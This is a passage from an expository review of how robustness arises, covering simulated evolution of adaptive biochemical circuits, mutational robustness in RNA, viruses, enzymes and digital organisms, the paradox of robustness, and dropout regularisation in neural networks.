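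Such a loop does not guarantee robust adaptation. Some kind of negative feedback loop occurs in 11,070 of the wirings, but only 389 of those are among the 395 that adapt robustly. An incoherent feedforward loop occurs in 2,916, of which 229 adapt robustly. Whether a wiring contains an integrator can also depend on its rate constants. In one of the feedback circuits, C activates B and B inhibits C. If both enzymes that change B work at saturation, B integrates the error in C, as methylation does in chemotaxis. Without saturation, the integration is leaky and adaptation is only approximate.

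The Q-values that Ma and colleagues give as examples run from 5 to 133, so even the best of these wirings works for only 1.3% of its parameter sets. A circuit with a low Q-value can still tolerate sizeable parameter changes, because the sets came from a very wide range, a factor of 100 for the enzymes' speeds and 100,000 for the concentrations at which they reach half speed. If ten parameters each have to lie in a particular half of their range, on a logarithmic scale, a random set has one chance in 1,024 of working, which gives a Q-value of about 10. Yet a circuit in the middle of the working region could tolerate a threefold change in any one of its enzyme speeds. Q is a good measure of how easily a random search finds the working region, but a poorer measure of how a circuit already inside it responds to small mutations.

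A high Q-value also does not mean that a circuit's set point stays the same when its parameters change. The test compares the circuit's output only with its earlier level, so two parameter sets can both pass even if their outputs settle at different levels, as in *E. coli* cells with different amounts of CheR.

Jørgensen, Sturrock and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data*, used a different method, a random search that favors circuits with few links. They found 31 adaptive wirings, all in the same two classes. Because they used the same test of adaptation, this confirms the map for such models but adds little about real cells.

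### What the fitness score rewards

A pass mark gives no credit for reducing the error below 2%, and no guidance to a circuit that is still far from passing. Simulated evolution therefore usually uses a graded score. François and Siggia (2008), in *A case study of evolutionary computation of biochemical adaptation*, combined two quantities. One is D, the largest departure of the output from its old resting level after a step in the input. The other is E, the lasting difference between the old and new resting levels. Rajat Singhania and John Tyson, who later adapted the method in *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, give the fitness as

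f = D/(E + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the error is zero.

This formula gives near-perfect adaptation almost as high a score as perfect adaptation. With ε = 0.05, the value that Singhania and Tyson used, a circuit with D = 0.9 and E = 0.05 scores 9. Cutting the error to 0.005 raises the score to 16.4, but removing the rest of the error raises it only to 18. At E = 0.0005, removing the remaining error raises the score by just 1%, as much as a 1% larger peak would. Selection for a smaller error is therefore strong until the error is small compared with ε, and very weak after that.

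The necessity theorems concern an error of exactly zero, so they do not strictly apply to circuits that evolve under such a score. Strong feedback without an integrator could also score well if it acted slowly enough to let the output peak first.

*Untangling the hairball* (Proulx-Giraldeau, Rademaker and François, 2017) used a different fitness formula, D + ε/E, which maintains selection for exactness because halving the error E always doubles the second term. Its program simplified circuits by pushing rate constants toward zero or infinity, as long as the fitness did not fall. The program started with a feedback circuit whose arbitrary constants did not produce adaptation, and turned it into one that holds a quantity at a value independent of the input, as integral control does. The kind of step allowed probably mattered too, because perfect saturation is a limit in which the concentration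 needed for half speed goes to zero. A search that can jump to such limits can reach an exact integrator, whereas mutations of ordinary size can only approach one.

A single step in the input is also a narrow test. A circuit can score well if its output settles at the same value for the two input levels the simulation compares, even if it would settle at a different value for a third level.

### Evolution from random networks

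François and Siggia built small networks at random from interactions that model transcription, phosphorylation and binding between proteins. In each generation, the 25 fittest of 50 networks produced 50 mutated offspring. A mutation could change any rate constant, add or remove an interaction, or make a different protein the output.

After many generations, the simulations produced two circuits. In one, a feedforward design, the signal raises two proteins that have opposite effects on the output. In the other, two components bind and leave the system as a pair, much as z1 and z2 do in the antithetic controller. Rockefeller University's *Simulator allows scientists to predict evolution's next best move* reports that the same series of mutations built the network every time the simulation restarted. The description of *φ-evo*, a program that can rerun these simulations, suggests that results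 vary more, because such computations typically produce several networks with different wirings, for adaptation as for other tasks.

François and Siggia found that any reasonable combination of the two quantities in the fitness led to the same adaptive networks. They also found that a path of continuously improving fitness always leads to perfect adaptation, and concluded that their choice of mutation rates did not bias the outcome. In their view, evolution favors networks that selection can assemble quickly from random mutations. These are not necessarily the networks that best tolerate further mutation.

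Their argument about bias concerns only how often each kind of mutation occurs. The choice of which kinds to allow clearly affects which circuits can evolve, because a simulation with no binding between proteins could not have produced the second circuit.

### Why feedforward loops persist

Singhania and Tyson separated mutations that change the strength of an interaction from mutations that change the wiring. In their model, the activity X of each protein follows

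dX/dt = γ(F(W) − X).

Here W is a weighted sum of the influences on the protein, F is an S-shaped function that turns this sum into a target between 0 and 1, and γ determines how quickly the activity approaches the target. A "micro-mutation" changes the size of a weight, while a "macro-mutation" changes its sign or switches an interaction on or off. The model excludes self-regulation, so three proteins have six possible interactions and 3⁶ = 729 wirings. A circuit got a fitness of zero if its output fell instead of rising after the signal.

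In a first exploration with both kinds of mutation, all 28 wirings that scored above 6 contained an incoherent feedforward loop. Singhania and Tyson then let individual wirings evolve by micro-mutations alone, to see how high each could score. The table shows four of these wirings, with the proteins labeled as in the map above.

| Type of circuit | Interactions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback onto A | A activates B and C; B inhibits A | 9.80 |
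| Feedforward | A activates B and C; B inhibits C | 15.25 |
| Both | A activates B and C; B inhibits A and C | 17.15 |
| Feedback from C | A activates C; C activates B; B inhibits C | 3.13 |

These scores largely explain how circuits evolved when their wiring could also mutate. A circuit with feedback onto A needs only one new interaction, inhibition of C by B, to gain a feedforward loop and raise its attainable score by 75%. Losing the feedback afterward would lower that score by only 11%. Nearly all of the 18 wirings with this kind of feedback but no such feedforward loop evolved into circuits with both. In one simulation that began with feedback from C, some of the final circuits had a feedforward loop and no feedback loop.

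Singhania and Tyson call the feedforward loops evolutionarily stable. The loops persist because selection removes the damaged copies, even though many mutations break them. Any wiring has 12 possible macro-mutations, and six of them break the loop, because each of its three interactions can change in two ways. The simple feedforward circuit in the table has no backup, so all six leave it with very low fitness. The circuit with both loops is better protected, because if it loses B's inhibition of C, it still has its feedback onto A. This is redundancy of the kind described in the first section, though nothing in the score rewards it directly.

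The low score of feedback from C is the most informative number in the table for the question of integrators. This wiring becomes an exact integrator in the model of Ma and colleagues when the enzymes acting on B are saturated. In Singhania and Tyson's equations, however, B always relaxes toward its target at a rate γ of at least 0.1, a leak that no mutation can remove. Their simulations therefore compare feedforward loops against imperfect feedback, and cannot show whether selection would prefer a feedforward loop to an integrator.

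Leaving out self-regulation ruled out another way to achieve adaptation. In some of the wirings that Ma and colleagues mapped, B activates itself, and the logarithm of B then integrates the error. So the winning structure depends on which mutations are possible and on what the equations allow a mutated parameter to do.

These restrictions do not fully explain the preference for feedforward loops. Feedforward circuits also performed better than feedback circuits in the study by Ma and colleagues, whose equations allow both kinds of integrator. Yet Ma and colleagues knew of no clear case in which a living system used a feedforward circuit to adapt well. One possible reason they give is cooperativity, in which several molecules act together and make a reaction respond more steeply. This helps an enzyme to saturate, as feedback requires, but disrupts the proportionality between A and B that the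 feedforward design needs. Singhania and Tyson cite later work that attributes near-perfect adaptation in the amoeba *Dictyostelium* to an incoherent feedforward loop, so natural examples may have been overlooked rather than absent.

### Robustness to inputs and robustness to parameters

Selecting circuits for robustness to their input might make them robust to changes in their own parameters as a side effect. Shreif and Periwal (2014), in *A Network Characteristic That Correlates Environmental and Genetic Robustness*, looked for such a link in random, unevolved circuits. They examined every three-node wiring and more than 50,000 wirings at each size of 5, 10, 15 and 30 nodes, with many random parameter sets for each wiring. They measured how robust the resting output was to a lasting change in the input and to changes in the rate constants. The second measure is stricter than the Q-value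 because it requires the output level itself to stay the same.

They treated circuits with a transient response separately from all others. In a transient response, the output peaks and then returns at least partway to its earlier level. The table gives the slope of the line relating the logarithms of the two measures, and the correlation r, which is 1 when all the points lie on a rising line.

| Nodes | Slope, transient response | r | Slope, other circuits | r |
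|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A slope of 1 would mean that wirings ten times less sensitive to their input tend to be ten times less sensitive to their parameters. Shreif and Periwal emphasize that the slope approaches this value in large circuits with a transient response. But the correlations are modest. Among those circuits, sensitivity to input accounts for 11% to 32% of the variation in sensitivity to parameters, and this share does not rise steadily with circuit size.

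The slope is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shreif and Periwal used the line halfway between two ordinary regression lines, one predicting each measure from the other. If the measures are almost unrelated, one of those lines is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical, so the line between them has a slope near 1. Their results include such a case, with a slope of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.01.

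That case appeared when they divided the parameters of the three-node circuits into seven groups. The correlation was 0.97 for one group of parameters that affect the input node, and 0.32, 0.12 and 0.01 for the three groups that affect the output node. A high correlation near the input is expected, because equations of this type multiply the input by a rate constant, so raising the constant by 10% has exactly the same effect as raising the input by 10%. The product au in the toy circuit of the first section behaves the same way. Parameters near the output can move the set point, and the ability to reject changes in the input does not prevent this.

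Shreif and Periwal conclude that a transiently responsive circuit that evolves to withstand its environment will probably also become robust to certain genetic changes. Their correlation makes this side effect plausible only for parameters through which the input acts. Because no circuit in the study evolved, the correlation cannot show that mutation itself created any pressure for robustness.

### Evolution with and without parameter noise

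The direct test would be to evolve adaptation circuits twice, once with parameters fixed during scoring and once with parameters that change during scoring, and compare their structures. None of the adaptation studies above did this. Their mutations changed parameters between generations, but each circuit's parameters stayed constant while its response to the signal was scored. A lineage could still benefit if more of its offspring survived mutation, which is a population-level effect.

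The closest comparable studies are of circuits that oscillate. In *Designing synthetic networks in silico*, researchers first evolved oscillating networks without rewarding robustness, then changed the reaction rates at random. Only about 60 of the networks still oscillated for more than 10% of the changed parameter sets, and fewer than 20 did so for 20% of them. They then evolved more networks with robustness as an additional objective. Noman, Monjo and colleagues (2015), in *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks*, also designed an evolutionary algorithm to search for robust wirings. But an oscillator has no set point to maintain, so neither study tests whether parameter noise favors an integrator.

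For adaptation, such noise could plausibly reverse the ranking of the circuits. In the simple feedforward circuit of the previous section, a 10% change in a rate constant moves the resting level by about 10%, or about 0.05 if the circuit is scaled to rest at 0.5. If the constant changed during the test and this shift counted as error, then with ε = 0.05 the denominator of the fitness would double, halving the score. An integral controller would lose almost nothing under the same change, provided it had time to settle and the change did not affect its set point.

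## Populations under mutation: RNA, viruses, proteins and digital organisms

Mutational robustness, the degree to which an organism's function survives mutations, benefits only the organism's descendants, because some of them will carry new mutations. Likewise, the simulated circuits in the previous section gained nothing from robustness to parameter changes, because their parameters stayed constant during scoring.

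*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) shows how robustness can spread even when genotypes reproduce equally fast. Two genotypes, A and B, have the same reproduction rate. Half of all offspring carry a mutation, and every mutation is either neutral, with no effect on fitness, or lethal. One mutation in ten is neutral for A and one in five for B, so 55% of A's offspring survive and 60% of B's. If the survivors inherit their parent's robustness, B's descendants outgrow A's by about 9% per generation. If almost every offspring carried a mutation, B's descendants would multiply about twice as fast as A's.

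This argument depends on inheritance. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) reports that robustness cannot evolve in the widely used "house-of-cards" model, in which a mutant's fitness is independent of its parent's. Mutants of every genotype then have the same average fitness, so no lineage can be more robust than another.

### The eigenvalue of a neutral network

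A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same function, connected by single mutations. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) works out how a large population spreads over such a network, assuming that all genotypes on the network are equally fit and that all others are much less fit.

A chain of three genotypes, A–B–C, is enough to show the result. A and C each have one neutral neighbor and B has two, so the average is 4/3, or 1.33. An evenly spread population would not stay even, because B receives surviving mutants from both sides. Every genotype loses the same fraction of its members to mutation and gains mutants in proportion to the combined share of its neutral neighbors. Once the shares (P) stop changing, this combined share must be the same multiple λ of each genotype's own share:

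P_B = λP_A

P_A + P_C = λP_B

P_B = λP_C

The solution is λ = √2, or about 1.41, with about 29% of the population at A, 41% at B and 29% at C. The average individual then has 0.293 × 1 + 0.414 × 2 + 0.293 × 1 = 1.41 neutral neighbors. This average equals λ because the left sides of the three equations count each genotype's share once for every neighbor it has, so they add up to the average number of neighbors, while the right sides add up to λ.

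The same reasoning works for any connected network. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of genotypes one mutation apart and a 0 otherwise. The average number of neutral neighbors in a large population equals the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Neither the mutation rate nor the fitness of the genotypes affects this eigenvalue. It is larger than the average number of neighbors across the network, counting each genotype equally, unless all genotypes have the same number of neighbors.

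Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this on simulated RNA molecules 18 units long that had to fold into a particular shape. Their neutral network has 51,028 members. Each molecule has 54 possible single mutants, of which between 1 and 24 are also on the network, with an average of 12.0. These are its neutral neighbors. The network's largest eigenvalue is 15.7, and populations of 10,000 converged to the same average number of neutral neighbors, whether they started from a molecule with 5 or one with 24. That is 31% more than the network average, but 71% of mutations still took a molecule off the network.

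Selection for this gain is weak when mutations are rare. If one offspring in a thousand carries a mutation, a genotype whose mutant offspring all survive would leave at most 0.1% more surviving offspring than one whose mutant offspring all die.

### Large and small populations

In a small population, chance outweighs such a slight advantage. This happens when the product of the population size M and the mutation rate μ, the chance that an offspring carries a mutation, is much smaller than 1. The whole population then shares one genotype most of the time, and mutants appear only occasionally. A mutant off the neutral network soon dies out, while a neutral one has a 1/M chance of taking over, which moves the population one step along the network.

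On the three-genotype chain, a population at A is as likely to move to B as a population at B is to move to A. The population therefore spends a third of its time at each genotype and has 1.33 neutral neighbors on average. A harmful mutation removes one individual and leaves the population at the same genotype, so robust genotypes have no advantage. In the RNA simulations, the average stayed near 12.0 when Mμ was below 1 and reached 15.7 only when Mμ was about 500. Gradient training usually follows a single network, which cannot spread out as a population can, so any preference for robust weights must have another source.

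Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, tested how population size affects the mutational robustness of a cytochrome P450, an enzyme they produced in *E. coli*. In each generation they copied its gene with an error-prone method that introduced an average of 1.4 mutations. A mutant passed if it had at least 75% of the starting enzyme's total activity. In the large population, they tested 435 mutants per generation for 15 generations, and all that passed contributed equally to the next generation. They also ran 22 populations of one gene each for 25 generations, testing one mutant at a time and keeping it if it passed or returning to its parent if it failed.

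At the start, 48% of random mutants still worked. At the end, 50% did in the large population and 39% in the small ones, each with an error of about 2 percentage points. Most of the difference therefore arose because the small populations lost robustness. The vast majority of random sequences do not encode stable enzymes, so a protein tends to drift toward the lowest stability that selection allows, but the large population resisted this drift.

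The starting gene may already have been about as robust as evolution in a large population can make it. It came from a population of 174 that had evolved for 16 generations by a similar procedure. Bloom and colleagues estimated that 35% of mutations are neutral for an average gene on the P450 network, and 51% for the average gene in a large population. The experiment had only one large population, but between 45% and 52% of its mutants worked at every measurement.

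Whether an organism meets the condition depends on its population size and mutation rate. For a typical protein, the product of the two is roughly 10 to 100 in bacteria and probably much higher in many viruses. Bloom and colleagues think it is too small in humans and other multicellular organisms for their proteins to gain robustness in this way.

### Survival of the flattest

When functional genotypes differ in fitness, robustness can outweigh faster reproduction. Suppose that each new genome carries U new mutations on average, scattered at random, and that each mutation is neutral with probability v and otherwise lethal. The chance that an offspring has no lethal mutation is exp(−U(1 − v)), so a type with fitness w multiplies in each generation by

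growth = w·exp(−U(1 − v)).

Compare a fast type with w = 1 and v = 0.3 to a robust type with w = 0.9 and v = 0.7. At U = 0.1, their growth factors are 0.93 and 0.87, so the fast type wins. At U = 1, they are 0.50 and 0.67. The two types grow equally fast at

U = ln(1/0.9)/(0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 0.26,

and above this threshold the robust type wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. They picture fitness as the height of a landscape of genotypes, where a robust type occupies a low but flat peak, much as a flat minimum does in the loss landscape of a network.

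If the fittest type has no neutral mutations (v = 0), growth is w·e^(−U), regardless of the rest of the fitness landscape. According to Wilke and Adami, population geneticists treated this as the general answer for over 30 years, although its derivation relied on that assumption.

A genotype that has lost its function can also be very robust, because further mutations do it little harm. If such a type has w = 0.4 and v = 1, it outcompetes the fast type once U exceeds about 1.3. Selection for flatness can therefore work against a function as well as protect it. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) analyzes the error threshold, the mutation rate above which a population loses its genetic information. In the paper's simple model, crossing this threshold resembles a more robust type outcompeting a less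 robust one.

Wolff and Krug (2009), in *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models*, calculated how much a broad fitness peak helps a population under mutation. They studied long sequences of two symbols that function as long as no more than a fraction x of their positions are wrong. Mutation lowers the population's growth rate by U(1 − 2√(x(1 − x))). Compared with tolerating no errors, tolerating them at 1% of positions removes about 20% of this loss, and tolerating them at 10% removes 60%. For very long sequences, the benefit depends on x and not on the absolute number of tolerable errors.

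The width of a peak matters even more when many traits mutate together. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for a bell-shaped peak where every birth changes every trait slightly at random. If the typical change is a tenth of the peak's width, the population grows at 95% of the best type's rate when there is one trait, but at only 37% when there are 20. On a peak half as wide, the rate with 20 traits falls to 14%. A population with 20 traits would therefore grow faster on the wider peak even if that peak were only 40% as high. Harris adds that this model, in which mutations have no preferred direction, does not suit AI systems that design their own successors.

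These results describe the long run. *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones* (Blundell, Gallagher and Fink, 2012) showed that a population can lose many members before it reaches the well-connected part of its network. The paper measures this loss by the network's "regularity", q. A population that starts evenly spread over the network ends up q times as large as one that starts in the final distribution. Suppose one network has q = 0.25 and another has q = 0.70, values that occur in the paper's examples. If the first gives 1% faster long-run growth, its population still needs about 103 generations to overtake the other. An environment that changes more often than that would favor the less robust network.

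*Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports that the threshold also depends on population size. Populations on flat peaks do not always win at high mutation rates. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, they replicated about as fast overall as populations on steep peaks but lost all but one pairwise competition.

### Tests with programs, viroids and viruses

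Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited resources. Wilke and Adami review an experiment from 2001 in which they and their colleagues let 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations, once at a low mutation rate and once at a rate four times as high. They selected the 12 pairs of descendants with the largest differences in copying speed. Without mutations, the strain from the low-rate environment was at least 50% faster in every pair and more than ten times faster in two. The low-rate strains won all 12 competitions at low mutation rates, but at high rates they lost all 12 and went extinct. In one pair, the outcome reversed at a mutation rate of about 1.25. The experiment shows that a high mutation rate can produce robust types as well as favor them.

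*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a similar change in simulated organisms made from neural networks. As these evolved at a high mutation rate, lethal mutations became rarer, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common.

Evidence from living systems came later. In 2006 Codoñer's group experimented with viroids, short RNA molecules that infect plants and encode no proteins. According to the summary in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007), a slow but genetically varied viroid species improved its performance relative to a faster, more uniform one when the plants were exposed to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations.

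A species can be genetically varied because it tolerates many mutations or because it mutates more often. The two species belong to different viroid families, and *Evolutionary Constraints to Viroid Evolution* cites an estimate that viroids of the more varied family mutate ten times as often. *Different rates of spontaneous mutation of chloroplastic and nuclear viroids* later found a difference in mutation rate by sequencing. The improvement under ultraviolet light is therefore better evidence of robustness than the genetic variety is.

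Sanjuán and colleagues then compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which has an RNA genome. Population A came from a genome assembled in the laboratory, and population B from a natural isolate. They let both adapt to the same cell culture for about 100 generations, after which neither improved further.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of log fitness among 1,000 clones | 2.05 | 0.23 |
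| Mutations found per 10,000 nucleotides | 1.35 | 2.91 |
| Harmful mutations per genome and generation | 0.062 | 0.112 |
| Average fitness cost of a harmful mutation | 0.443 | 0.061 |

B carried more mutations than A, yet its members differed much less in fitness. For the last two rows, the researchers kept 24 lineages from each population as small as possible for about 25 generations, so that selection could remove few harmful mutations. Harmful mutations were not clearly more frequent in either population, but they were much milder in B.

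A won in direct competition with B. When Sanjuán and colleagues added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, A's advantage shrank, and B won at doses above about 30 micrograms per milliliter. B also did better as the dose of a second mutagen increased. Sequencing showed that B still carried more mutations than A after treatment, so it had not simply kept the chemical out of its genome.

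The growth formula above allows only neutral and lethal mutations, so it leaves out the robustness that comes from mutations being milder. In a standard model, the severity of harmful mutations should not matter in the long run, because a mild mutation harms each carrier less but persists longer before selection removes it, so it does the same total harm. Sanjuán and colleagues conclude that this model fails at high mutation rates. Another possibility is that the competitions ended before the mild mutations had done their full harm. Either way, B was more robust before the mutagen was added, so the experiment shows that selection can favor robustness but not that frequent mutation created it.

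RNA viruses have high mutation rates, yet they are generally very sensitive to mutation. Sanjuán and colleagues attribute this partly to their small, compact genomes, which have little redundancy. This sensitivity is compatible with the eigenvalue result, because even the best-connected part of a neutral network, where a large population concentrates, may be poorly connected.

### What changes inside

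Stability explains at least part of the P450 enzyme's robustness to mutation. Proteins from the large population withstood more heat and more urea, a chemical that unfolds proteins, than those from the small populations. Many mutations make a protein slightly less stable, and it stops working when too little stability is left. A protein with extra stability can keep working after several such mutations, a safety margin that requires neither feedback nor duplicate parts.

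The cause of robustness is less clear in digital organisms, and Wilke and Adami wrote that they did not understand it well. Robustness evolves even when genome length is fixed, so it does not require adding inactive code. Wilke and Adami suggested that the organisms recode their information to be more fault-tolerant, sometimes by adding redundancy and sometimes by giving up highly optimized functions.

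In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that as the organisms adapted to a high mutation rate, the share of neutral mutations rose, in many cases to as much as 30%, and the effects of different mutations became independent of one another. Before they adapted, two mutations together did less harm than their separate effects would suggest, as happens when the first breaks most of what the second would have broken. They concluded that vital sections of the code had become less entangled. This fits Wentworth's expectation, described in the first section, that broad optima should be modular.

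In *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype*, Kaneko and Kikuchi (2020) compared evolved gene networks with randomly sampled ones of the same fitness to separate the effect of evolution from the effect of high fitness. Each network had 32 genes and 80 regulatory links, and its fitness was the change in an output gene when an input switched on. Only about one random network in 10¹⁶ had a fitness of 0.99 or more, so they found these with a sampling method from statistical physics.

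Evolved and sampled networks were equally robust below a fitness of about 0.5. At a fitness of 0.99 or above, removing a link usually either had little effect or destroyed the response. Evolved networks most often had 3 essential links, meaning links whose removal destroyed the response, while sampled networks most often had 15. About the same number of genes could influence the output in both groups, so the evolved networks had not become robust by using fewer genes.

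Mutation also affected how the networks worked. Some networks are bistable, meaning they can settle into either of two states at the same input. Networks in this model tend to become bistable as their fitness approaches the maximum, but evolving networks did so later than random sampling would suggest. Many bistable networks were fragile, and Kaneko and Kikuchi conclude that selection under mutation caused the delay. Pressure for robustness can thus influence which mechanism a population uses when several are available. At very high fitness, bistability may be the only option, as all highly fit networks in an earlier version of the model were bistable.

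A duplicated gene provides a spare that can help an organism survive mutations, but maintaining spares uses resources. Wilke and Adami cite a theoretical argument that, if redundancy has this drawback, selection favors it only in small populations and minimizes it in large ones. They also report Andreas Wagner's analyses of yeast, which found that duplicate genes contribute little to its robustness. Most of it comes from interactions among genes with unrelated functions, so when one gene fails, others with different functions compensate.

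An integrator is one form of such distributed compensation. In the toy circuit in the first section, z changes to make up for a change in the parameter a, although z is not a spare copy of a. But compensation among unrelated genes does not show that yeast contains integrators, because a network can compensate in many other ways.

A single gene can also hide the effects of mutations in many others. The protein Hsp90 helps unstable proteins keep their working shape. When biologists disabled it in fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis*, genetic differences that previously had no visible effect began to alter the organisms. Hsp90 may have evolved because it protects against mutations, but Wilke and Adami leave open whether that is its main role.

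### Robustness from noise during development

Random noise, as well as mutation, can make a system robust to mutation. In *Shaping Robust System through Evolution*, Kaneko (2008) simulated networks of 64 genes that switch one another on and off. All genes start switched off, and fitness depends on whether eight output genes end up on. Noise of strength σ disturbs the activity of every gene during the run. In each generation, Kaneko ran each of 200 networks 200 times, kept the quarter with the highest average fitness and changed individual links in their copies.

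The results fell into three ranges:

- Below σ ≈ 0.04, the best networks reached maximum fitness, but many of their mutants did very badly, even after many generations.
- Between about 0.04 and 0.12, nearly the whole population reached maximum fitness, and the best networks tolerated changes to several links.
- Above about 0.12, the noise was so strong that even the best networks fell short of maximum fitness.

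The lower threshold fell when Kaneko reduced the mutation rate.

The noise changed the activity of genes but not the links between them, so robustness to changes in the links was a side effect. A plausible reason is that a network can reliably reach its target under noise only if small deviations along the way do not change its final state. A changed link also causes deviations, which the same tolerance absorbs. This side effect is stronger than the correlation that Shreif and Periwal found between robustness to inputs and robustness to parameters, perhaps because the noise here disturbs every gene, not only the one that receives the input.

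Noise also selects for robustness more directly than mutation does. Noise that disrupts development lowers the individual's own fitness, whereas a fragile genome harms only those descendants that mutate. Tolerating noise can therefore be a large advantage even when mutations are rare. But this noise changes too quickly for an integrator to correct, so it is no particular reason to expect one.

### The paradox of robustness

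The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has argued that a robust system tends to end up with worse parts, an effect he calls the paradox of robustness. System-level protection hides the faults of individual components, which weakens selection against those faults.

For example, suppose that a defective enzyme shifts some output by 10%, which lowers fitness by 1%, and that the loss of fitness grows with the square of the shift. Feedback that removes nine tenths of the shift reduces the loss to 0.01%. In a population of 1,000, chance overwhelms fitness differences much smaller than about 0.1%, so selection would have removed the defective enzyme before the feedback evolved but has almost no effect on it afterward. Since mutations damage enzymes far more often than they improve them, the enzyme gradually gets worse. The organism then needs the feedback, and any further layer of protection allows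 the parts it protects to decay more. The system becomes more complicated but works no better than a simpler one with good parts.

Some of the evidence above fits Frank's argument. Bloom and colleagues began with a P450 from a project to maximize its activity. Its activity, stability and expression all declined during the 16 generations in which they required less activity. The argument would also lead us to expect the hidden genetic differences that appear without Hsp90.

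One reply is that the decay has a limit, because every buffer works only over a certain range. In the toy integral circuit, the parameter a can fall from 1 to 0.2 without changing the settled output, so selection on that output doesn't prevent the fall. Below 0.2, regulation fails and selection acts on a again.

However, a circuit with a = 0.2 is no longer robust, since any further decrease in a is harmful. The eigenvalue result also implies that a large population will tend to stay away from such limits, where fewer mutations are neutral. The large P450 population kept its robustness in this way, while the small ones drifted closer to the limit. Frank's decay should therefore be greatest where populations are small or mutations are rare.

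Feedback also does not protect the parameters that determine the set point. In the antithetic controller of the second section, selection on the two production rates μ and θ remains as strong as before. An organism with an integrator might therefore have a few precise components that determine the set point and many imprecise ones.

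## Dropout: training with units removed at random

Dropout disturbs an artificial neural network during training, much as noise disturbed Kaneko's gene networks during the runs that determined their fitness. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a simple function of the result. At every training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p to keep the average output the same. The training program computes the loss of the resulting network, adjusts the weights to lower it, and draws a new random selection of units for the next step. After training, all the units are active. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes an older variant that scales the weights down after training instead of scaling the outputs up during it.

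Silencing a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout changes the network's own parameters. The change is drastic but lasts only one step, which is too short for an integrator to correct it. Any compensation has to happen within that step, either because other active units already serve the same function or because later layers respond to the missing output.

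The inventors of dropout wanted to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal explain in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) that dropout drew on sexual reproduction, which makes each gene work with a changing set of other genes, as dropout does with units.

### The penalty on concentrated weight

In linear regression, the average effect of dropout has an exact formula. The model predicts a target y as a weighted sum of features, ŷ = Σ w_j·x_j. With dropout on the features, each term becomes w_j·x_j·m_j/(1 − p), where m_j is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. The factor m_j/(1 − p) has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). The average prediction is therefore still ŷ, and because the features drop out independently, the variances of the terms add up. The expected squared error is the squared error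 of the average prediction plus this variance:

(y − ŷ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ w_j²·x_j².

Summed over all training examples, this is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of

p/(1 − p) · Σ w_j²·‖x_j‖²,

where ‖x_j‖² is the sum of the squared values of feature j over the examples.

Suppose that two features are identical, each with ‖x_j‖ = 1, and that their weights must add up to 1. At p = 0.5, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1. The penalty is 1 if one feature has all the weight, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the two share it equally. With one feature, the prediction is always either zero or twice the correct value, but with two it is exactly right half the time. A hundred identical features sharing the weight equally would reduce the penalty to 0.01. Dropout therefore directly pushes training toward the design with a hundred parallel routes from the first section.

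If the weights can add up to less than 1, dropout also weakens the function, but redundancy reduces this effect. For a target equal to the feature itself, the best total weight at p = 0.5 is 0.5 with one copy of the feature, 0.67 with two and 0.99 with a hundred, which is nearly full strength.

Many training programs add a penalty on squared weights, which would also split the weight between identical features. The dropout penalty instead depends on each feature's contribution, w_j·x_j, so making a feature ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller would not reduce the penalty.

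Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, prove the same formula for networks of any depth, with units in place of features, provided that the loss is squared error and dropout acts only on the last layer before the output. To check the formula, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, some with dropout and some with the penalty but no dropout. Both kinds of network classified more than 88% of new images correctly, compared with 79% for a network with neither.

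The formula allows no feedback. Only the output comes after the last hidden layer, so no other unit can respond when a unit in that layer is dropped. Training can therefore lower the penalty only by spreading the function over more units or by weakening it.

### Equal units and aligned units

Mianjy and colleagues analyze this penalty's effect on a linear network with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. They define a hidden unit's importance as the norm of its incoming weights times the norm of its outgoing weights. If the network's inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the penalty is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared importances. They prove that all hidden units are equally important in every network that minimizes the loss under dropout.

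The proof uses the fact that, for a given total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal. It also shows that one can always rewrite the weights so that the importances are equal and their total is as small as possible, without changing what the network computes. A network with unequal units therefore has an equivalent network with a lower penalty.

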